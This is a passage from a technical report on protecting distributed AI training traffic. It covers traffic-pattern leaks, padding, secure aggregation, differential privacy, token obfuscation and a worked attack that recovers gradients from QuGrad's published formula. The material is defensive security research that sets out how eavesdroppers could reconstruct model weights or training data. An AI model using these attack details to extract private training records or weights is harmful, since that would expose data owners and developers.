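Here Δ is the average difference between the activities in some measured feature of the traffic, C is the limit on how much the network distorts the traffic, L is how strongly the feature responds to distortion, and ρ is the share of the difference that the observer can still measure. If Δ, L and ρ are all 1 and C is 0.2, the minimum leak is 0.065 bits. At C = 0.5 the minimum falls to zero, so the theorem no longer guarantees a leak. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an operator who accepts enough distortion and wasted bandwidth.

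Constant-rate sending removes most of the pattern. The sites always transmit at the same speed and send encrypted filler when they have no real data. If the two sites in the example kept a 5 Gbps link full, it would carry 125 gigabytes in each direction every 200 seconds, and only 24 of those would be real data.

Spreading the transfer more evenly reduces this waste. A link at 1 Gbps could carry the 24 gigabytes with only 4 percent extra traffic, but the update would take almost the whole round to arrive. Streaming DiLoCo reports that delays of up to ten steps did little harm. With 24 equal fragments and steps of 0.4 seconds, a 2 Gbps link could deliver each fragment within ten steps, though about half of its traffic would be filler.

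Training traffic inside a cluster is much burstier. *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues, 2024) reports peaks more than 60 times the average rate, over intervals as long as 5 milliseconds, on a test network training the image classifier ResNet-50. Sending constantly at the peak rate would waste nearly all the bandwidth. A gateway between sites can instead smooth the peaks by delaying data for a fraction of a second.

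Constant-rate sending caused a fairly small slowdown in a related test inside one machine. Banerjee, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators*, recorded how fast a chip read encrypted weights from memory while it ran six image classifiers. They found 74 percent of the boundaries between layers from this speed alone. When they made the read rate constant and padded the gaps, so many false boundaries appeared that the attack failed. The defense slowed the models by 14.6 percent on average and 19.3 percent at worst. Planning the reads in advance around the fixed rate limited the slowdown, and training traffic is regular enough for similar planning.

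To hide when a run starts, stops or fails, the filler traffic has to continue after the training machines stop sending data, so network equipment should generate it rather than the training software. On a dedicated fiber, filler may only use capacity the operator has already paid for. On a shared link, it takes bandwidth that other users need or adds to the operator's bill if the link is charged by volume.

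Padding messages so that they all look the same size is a measure with less overhead. Padding each 24-gigabyte exchange to 32 gigabytes would add 33 percent to the traffic. An eavesdropper who knew the format used 16 bits could learn from the message size only that the model had at most 16 billion weights, but could still see how often the sites synchronized.

FLINT shows how much that rhythm can matter. Shuvo and colleagues compressed updates where possible and padded them to 5 or 10 megabytes, which increased traffic by 14 to 89 percent. The attack still identified 79.8 percent of the samples correctly. It failed on every CNN sample padded to 5 megabytes, but identified 85.2 percent of those padded to 10 megabytes and every RNN sample at both sizes.

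An operator can also mix training traffic with backups, customer requests and other runs in one encrypted tunnel. This makes single rounds harder to see, but a steady interval lets the eavesdropper average many of them. Suppose the other traffic varies randomly by 100 Gbps, and synchronization adds 5 Gbps for 38 seconds of every 200. Averaging the 12,960 rounds in 30 days would reduce the random variation to about 0.9 Gbps, and the 5 Gbps burst would stand out. Varying the interval would prevent this, because the eavesdropper could no longer line up the rounds.

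### Recording now and decrypting later

An eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic and hope to steal the keys or break the encryption later. A large quantum computer could break many of the public-key methods that computers use today to agree on keys, but it would be much less of a threat to the encryption of the data itself if the secret key is long. Operators can reduce the risk by using newer key-agreement methods designed to resist quantum computers, or by delivering secret keys to both sites in advance.

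How much an attacker must store depends on what the sites send. If they send weights, the attacker in the example needs only one 24-gigabyte copy from the end of the run. If they send pseudo-gradients, the attacker needs the starting weights and the full set of updates, which takes up 311 terabytes in one direction over 30 days. If the sites agree on a new key every hour, the attacker also has to recover 720 keys, and missing one would leave a gap in the updates.

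A literature search found no study of this attack on training traffic. Its value would depend on how long decryption takes. Stolen weights become less valuable to a competitor as better models appear, and almost worthless if the developer publishes the model. Weights that enable serious misuse may stay dangerous for longer. Private training text, such as medical records, can remain sensitive for decades, so an operator should choose encryption that will last as long as anything in the traffic needs to stay secret.

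### Network taps for verifying AI agreements

Inspectors checking compliance with an AI agreement may want to see some of what an operator tries to hide from eavesdroppers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes tamper-evident taps that log random samples of the data entering and leaving AI chips. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that hashes all traffic entering or leaving a data center. The gateway would normally sit inside the site, where incoming traffic has already been decrypted. Inspectors would receive only the hashes but could later require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

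The gateway would also release packets on a fixed schedule, because an operator could otherwise hide messages in their timing. This would remove some of the timing information that an outside eavesdropper uses. The design still needs testing on real hardware, and it works only if the data center has no other connection.

Measuring traffic volume alone would be a weaker check. Cankaya and colleagues cite an earlier proposal to use bandwidth limits to control what kinds of work a cluster can do, but low-communication training makes such limits hard to set. In the simulation that Douillard reports, Decoupled DiLoCo needed less than half a percent of the bandwidth of data-parallel training, so a limit low enough to prevent data-parallel training between sites could still allow Decoupled DiLoCo.

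## Secure aggregation and differential privacy

Encrypting a link keeps outsiders from reading its traffic, but a server that merges the workers' updates has to decrypt them and can read each one. In federated learning, where the owners of the data often don't trust that server, researchers add secure aggregation, differential privacy or both. Each method changes the numbers workers send, so it also affects what an eavesdropper learns from an unencrypted link.

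### Masks that cancel in the sum

Secure aggregation lets a server add up the workers' updates without seeing any individual update. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a version for mobile phones that later protocols build on. Each pair of workers shares a random number, called a mask. One worker adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server sums the messages.

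Suppose three workers have pseudo-gradients of −0.38, −0.64 and 0.21. They multiply these by 100 to get whole numbers and work modulo 1,000, adding or subtracting 1,000 until each result lies between 0 and 999. Workers 1 and 2 share the mask 350, workers 1 and 3 share 720, and workers 2 and 3 share 145.

| Worker | Update | Masks | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −38 | +350 + 720 | 32 |
| 2 | −64 | −350 + 145 | 731 |
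| 3 | 21 | −720 − 145 | 156 |
| Sum | −81 | 0 | 919 |

Results above 500 represent negative numbers, so 919 means −81. The server divides by 100 and by the number of workers to get the average, −0.27.

The modular arithmetic hides the updates. If the masks are random numbers from 0 to 999, every message from 0 to 999 is equally likely whatever the update is. With ordinary addition, an unusually large message would suggest a large update, and rounding errors could stop the masks from canceling exactly.

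A real update needs a mask for every weight. To avoid sending them all, each pair of workers agrees on a short secret by Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Each worker combines its own private key with the other's public key, and both get the same secret, which someone who records only the public keys can't calculate. A pseudorandom generator then turns the secret into as many masks as the pair needs.

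### When a worker drops out

If worker 3 fails before sending its message, the other two messages add up to 763, which still contains the masks 720 and 145. The server has to remove these masks, so every worker splits its private key among the others at the start, using a method called secret sharing. Any t workers can rebuild the key together, while fewer than t learn nothing about it.

With t = 2, the worker chooses a line with a random slope whose value at 0 is the secret, and gives each of the others one point on the line. If the secret is 5, the slope is 3 and the arithmetic is modulo 11, the values at 1 and 2 are 8 and 0. Two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point fits every possible secret. The modulus must be prime so that division works, which makes the numbers a finite field.

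Once the server has rebuilt worker 3's key, it can calculate both masks and subtract them. This gives −102, the sum of the two remaining updates. But if worker 3 was only slow and its message of 156 arrives later, the server can add the masks back and read the private update, 21. *FederBoost* (2020) points out that a dishonest server could also lie about which workers had dropped out.

Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each worker add an extra mask of its own and split that mask's seed, along with its private key, among the other workers. The others reveal their shares of the private key if the worker drops out, or their shares of the seed if it stays. Honest workers never reveal both kinds of share for the same worker.

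*FederBoost* omits much of this machinery by assuming that the participants are large organizations that stay until the end. That assumption would suit a run in which every site waits for the others, but not Decoupled DiLoCo, which merges whatever has arrived. *Privacy-Preserving, Dropout-Resilient Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (2024) describes a simpler remedy, in which the remaining workers remove the missing worker's masks and resend their updates. Resending a 24-gigabyte update over a 5 Gbps link adds 38 seconds.

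### The cost for a few sites and a large model

Bonawitz and colleagues report that, with 16-bit values, the protocol sends 1.73 times as much data as unmasked updates for 1,024 users with about a million values each, and 1.98 times as much for 16,384 users with 17 million values each. Most of the increase comes from the modulus, which has to be large enough for the sum. Adding 1,024 16-bit numbers can produce a 26-bit result, so every message needs 26 bits per value. With four workers, each value needs only 18 bits, which would increase a 24-gigabyte update to 27 gigabytes.

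Coarser compression loses more of its benefit under secure aggregation. The 4-bit numbers in Streaming DiLoCo represent powers of two, and the workers would have to convert them to whole numbers before masking them. A sum over four workers would then need about 10 bits per value instead of 4.

Much of the later research tries to support more users. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies the main bottleneck as the server's work on the masks, which grows with the square of the number of users. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* presents a design in which each user's overhead grows much more slowly than the number of users. Four sites form only six pairs, so the size of the model matters more than the number of participants.

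An update to 12 billion weights is about 700 times as long as the largest vectors Bonawitz and colleagues mention. Each of four workers would need to generate 36 billion mask values per round, or 144 gigabytes at 32 bits each. A processor core with built-in encryption instructions can generate a few gigabytes per second, so a 28-core server would need a second or two. That is a short time if rounds are minutes apart, but the figure is an estimate, not a measurement on a model of that size.

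Sparse updates create a different problem, because masks cancel only if both workers send a value for the same weight. *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021) is one attempt to combine sparsification with secure aggregation. In another, *Secure Sparse Gradient Aggregation in Distributed Architectures* (van Rooij, van Rooij and colleagues, 2022), each worker proposes the positions of its largest entries. All the workers then send masked values for every proposed position and keep the rest for later, as in error feedback.

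Van Rooij and colleagues report no loss of accuracy compared with existing methods when four workers train image classifiers. Training failed when the workers shared randomly chosen positions instead. In the basic version, the lists of positions travel unmasked, so an eavesdropper can see which weights are changing most. Hiding the lists requires extra communication. SparseLoCo and PULSELoCo would need a similar step because their workers choose positions separately.

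### Who can still read the model

A tap on worker 1's uplink records the masked value 32, which reveals nothing about the worker's update. But the masks don't cover the server's reply. If the reply is readable, a tap on the downlink still captures the new weights, or the averages needed to rebuild them from known starting weights. Someone who reads every uplink, including the messages that remove the masks, can calculate the sum as the server does.

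In a ring all-reduce, the masks used in secure aggregation hide only the partial sums, making them look like random numbers. The masks cancel in the finished sums, so an eavesdropper still captures the same averages as without masking.

When one company owns all the sites, ordinary link encryption is the better protection. It hides individual updates, their sums and the model weights from outsiders, and the company has little reason to hide one site's update from another. Secure aggregation would mainly help if an intruder broke into the server that combines the updates, and even then the intruder could copy the model.

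Several hospitals might want to train a model together without showing each other their patients' records. Link encryption doesn't hide a hospital's update from the server that receives it, but secure aggregation does, because it reveals only the sum of the updates. The hospitals still need link encryption to keep the sum from outsiders. The sum contains information about all their data, though averaging over hospitals makes any one record harder to extract.

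Secure aggregation can't protect a worker if all the others cooperate against it, because they can subtract their own updates from the sum. With only two hospitals, each can always do this to the other. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, showed how a dishonest server can create the same situation by filling a round with fake participants that send zeros. They consider this realistic because Google researchers had added 189 devices of their own to the training of the company's phone keyboard. A few hospitals that know each other could detect fake participants more easily, but not secret cooperation between real ones.

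Masking also prevents useful checks. The validator in the Covenant-72B run scored each participant's upload before deciding whether to use it, which it could not have done with only the sum.

### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what the sum, or the finished model, can reveal about the data. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

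$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

At ε = 2, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 7.4, so if a result has a 1 percent chance of occurring without a particular document in the data, adding the document can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 percent, plus δ. The δ term is a tiny allowance for cases where the ε limit fails. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection.

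The usual way to train a neural network under this limit is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). In each step:

1. The worker computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch.
2. It scales down any gradient longer than a fixed limit C, so that no example contributes more than C. This is called clipping.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every entry. The noise has a standard deviation of σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
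4. It divides by the batch size and passes the result to the optimizer.

In the one-weight model, the gradients were −2 and −4. With C = 3, clipping changes the −4 to −3, so the sum is −5. With σ = 0.6, the noise has a standard deviation of σC = 1.8. If the random draw is 1.2, the sum becomes −3.8 and the average −1.9, instead of the original −3.

The differential privacy guarantee normally holds against someone who sees every noisy update, so it also holds against an eavesdropper who records the whole run. It extends to DiLoCo if the workers use noisy gradients for their local steps, because a pseudo-gradient then depends on the data only through those gradients.

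Each worker has to add noise to its message before the message leaves the site. If eight workers each add just enough noise to give the combined update a noise multiplier of 0.6, a single worker's message has an effective multiplier of only 0.21. Boenisch and colleagues call this arrangement distributed differential privacy. It relies on secure aggregation to hide the individual messages, but their attack uses fake participants to expose them. Workers can avoid relying on secure aggregation by each adding the full noise, but the noise in the combined update is then 2.8 times as large.

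### VaultGemma and the cost of training

Google has trained a language model with one billion weights using differential privacy from the start. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They describe the model as the largest open-weight model trained entirely with differential privacy.

Training required very large batches. The noise added to the summed gradients is the same size for any batch, so averaging over more examples shrinks it. With a noise multiplier of 0.614 and a billion weights, the noise vector is about 19,000 times as long as the largest gradient one sequence can contribute. Each batch therefore contained about 518,000 sequences, or 530 million tokens, more than 100 times the typical 4 million.

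The model processed about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four passes through its dataset, over 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips. The same computation could train a 12-billion-parameter model on 4.4 trillion tokens without differential privacy, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

The table gives benchmark scores for VaultGemma and two models trained without differential privacy, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

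| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Not all of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is due to privacy, because VaultGemma used the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for FactScore, which measures how many of a model's statements are factually correct. On topics related to AI, VaultGemma scored 43.2 percent, Gemma 3 51.9 and GPT-2 27.7. On science topics, VaultGemma was level with GPT-2.

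The guarantee did visibly reduce memorization. The researchers gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorized text, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorized some. An eavesdropper who had rebuilt VaultGemma's weights would therefore be unlikely to extract training text by prompting the model.

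### One example or a worker's whole dataset

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to one sequence at a time, and a long document takes up several sequences. Some documents could appear up to seven times in the training data, and each copy counts separately. For seven sequences together, the limit weakens to ε = 14, which guarantees almost nothing because it allows a probability to grow by a factor of 1.2 million.

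To protect all the millions of sequences in a worker's dataset, the operator would have to treat the worker's whole update as a single example, clip it to a length of C, and add noise scaled to C. This can work with a very large number of phones, but with eight sites the noise would overwhelm the combined update. That update has a length of at most 8C, while noise at VaultGemma's multiplier over 12 billion weights would have a length of about 67,000C.

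When a few sites train a model together, differential privacy is therefore practical only for protecting individual examples. It can limit what an eavesdropper learns about one patient's record, but it wouldn't hide that most of a hospital's patients have heart disease.

### Bounds on reconstruction

The definition concerns whether an example was in the data, but it also limits how well anyone can reconstruct the example. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, proved a bound for an attacker who knows every other training example. Let κ be the chance that the attacker's best guess is close enough without seeing the trained model. If training is ε-differentially private, the chance after seeing the model is at most

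$$\gamma = \kappa\, e^{\varepsilon}$$

Suppose a record contains a random six-digit code, so the baseline κ is one in a million. At ε = 2, the attacker's chance of recovering the code is at most 7.4 in a million, and δ adds a negligible amount. At ε = 10, it is at most 2.2 percent. At ε = 100, the setting Maity and Chakrabarti used, the bound is useful only for secrets with more than about 144 bits of randomness. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) notes that the bound means little without κ, which depends on how predictable the data is.

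Balle and colleagues also give a bound that suits Gaussian noise. Under this bound, for one step at VaultGemma's noise multiplier, an attacker who knows that the record was in that batch has at most about a 1 in 720 chance of guessing the code. The limit for the whole run is much lower because the trainer picks each batch at random and the attacker normally doesn't know which steps used the record. An operator who relies on this lower limit therefore has to keep the batch selection secret.

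*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) studies limits on the probability that an attacker can reconstruct training data when a model is trained with DP-SGD. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (2022) derives a minimum for the average error in the reconstructed data. Its basic result covers attackers whose guesses have no systematic bias, but real attackers use knowledge of how text or images normally look. The limit on success probability is easier to apply to text than the minimum average error, because a few wrong digits can make a reconstruction useless.

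### Why the noise does not protect the weights

The optimizer applies the noisy update, so the noise becomes part of the model. In the one-weight example, the average of −1.9 moves the weight from 1 to 1.19 at a learning rate of 0.1. An eavesdropper who reads −1.9 and knows the starting weight also gets 1.19. The weight would have been 1.3 without clipping and noise, but no site holds that version. Adding more noise therefore degrades the operator's model as much as the eavesdropper's copy.

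DP-SGD also leaves pipeline traffic unprotected. It adds noise only to the weight gradients at each site, so the activations that cross the link still contain the text.

### Replacing the words before training

Some defenses aim only to make gradient inversion fail. GHOST, the method in *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation*, replaces every token before fine-tuning with one that has a different meaning but a similar embedding. It discards candidates too closely related to the original, such as other forms of the same word. From the rest, it picks the combination that changes the model's internal values least. In one example, "The compromise apparently ends six months of stalled negotiations" becomes "Becauseromising bizarre concluded THREE kilometers had discouraged tensions".

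In tests on GPT-2 and three Llama models, DAGER's ROUGE-1 scores fell from 87–100 to 2–8. These low scores mean that the text that produced the gradient shared almost no words with the original, not that the attack failed to read the gradient. In the same tests, removing 99 percent of the gradient at random hardly affected DAGER. This is surprising because scattered missing entries should break the pattern DAGER looks for. The near-identical scores suggest that the pruning may have left the matrices DAGER uses intact.

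The researchers also tested five attacks in which the attacker had the complete replacement text and knew GHOST's settings. Four used embedding similarities to guess the original of each token. The fifth used a Llama model trained on a dataset on a similar subject to translate the replacement text back into ordinary sentences. The highest ROUGE-1 score was 29.

A stronger attack may be possible. GHOST is designed to keep the model's internal values close to those of the original sentence, so an attacker could search for a fluent sentence that produces similar values, which none of the five attacks did.

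The replacement also harms the model. BERT's accuracy on movie-review sentiment fell from 92 to 82 percent, and GPT-2's perplexity on emails rose from 11.1 to 19.1. The worst case was Llama-2 13B on news articles, where perplexity rose from 3.3 to 58.7. All the tests fine-tuned models that had already learned the language, whereas a model pre-trained on such text would learn to write nonsense.

### QuGrad's one key bit per value

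*Combating Deep Leakage from Gradients in Cross-Silo Federated Learning with QKD*, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, introduces QuGrad, which is meant for data centers that train together over long-distance links. QuGrad uses quantum key distribution, in which two sites exchange light particles to create a shared secret key. A key as long as the message would give perfect secrecy, but commercial devices produce only tens to hundreds of kilobits of key per second. QuGrad therefore uses one key bit for each 32-bit gradient value.

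If v is the gradient and s is the list of key bits, each 0 or 1, the worker sends

$$\hat v = a\,v - s, \qquad a = \frac{\langle v, s\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

where ⟨v, s⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If that sum is negative, the worker reverses all the signs of the message. The server knows s, removes it, and gets the gradient multiplied by a constant. This choice of a makes the message perpendicular to the gradient, which the researchers argue hides the most information from attacks that compare directions.

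The test used photographs of faces, an untrained network and an attack that relies on an image generator. QuGrad reduced the similarity between original and recovered images from 0.51 to 0.05, where 1 means that all measured features match. But the attack treated the intercepted numbers as an ordinary gradient and did not try to find the key.

The formula appears to let an eavesdropper do that. Suppose the gradient is (4, −3, 2, −1) and the key bits are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Then a is 1/30, and the worker sends (−0.87, −1.10, 0.07, −0.03). The first two numbers are close to −1 and the others are close to 0, so the eavesdropper can read off the key bits. Adding 1 to the first two numbers gives (0.13, −0.10, 0.07, −0.03), which is the gradient divided by 30. That is enough for an attack that compares only directions.

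The gap should be even clearer in a real network, where, with millions of weights and a rough balance of positive and negative values, the scaled gradient values would typically be below 0.001. This attack follows from the published formula and has not been run against QuGrad's software, but it is a strong reason not to rely on the method.

Wang and colleagues also leave the weights the server sends back unencrypted, so an eavesdropper gets the model in any case. They reject conventional encryption because it reuses keys, which might make it easier to break. But their test devices produced 1.5 megabits of key per second, enough for almost 6,000 fresh 256-bit keys every second. An operator with such devices could use those keys with standard encryption to hide entire messages in both directions.

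### Protections against the four leaks

In the table, the eavesdropper can record traffic in both directions on every link between the sites. The links are unencrypted unless the row mentions encryption.

| Protection | Weights | Data from updates | Data from activations | Traffic patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link encryption | Hidden while the keys stay secret | Hidden while the keys stay secret | Hidden while the keys stay secret | Visible |
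| Link encryption with padding to a constant rate | Hidden while the keys stay secret | Hidden while the keys stay secret | Hidden while the keys stay secret | Mostly hidden |
| Large batches and many local steps | Exposed | Full recovery unlikely; checks for a known text may work | Exposed | Visible |
| Compression | Exposed | No guarantee; some attacks still work on small batches | Exposed, sometimes with the token list | Visible, at lower volume |
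| Secure aggregation | Exposed through the sum or the returned weights | Single updates hidden, sum exposed | No protection | Visible |
| Differential privacy for single examples | Exposed, including the noise | Limited for each example, not for a whole dataset | No protection from DP-SGD | Visible |
| Token obfuscation | Exposed | Mostly hidden in tests on single sentences | Untested | Visible |
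| QuGrad | Exposed | Probably exposed, because the key bits show in the message | No protection | Visible |
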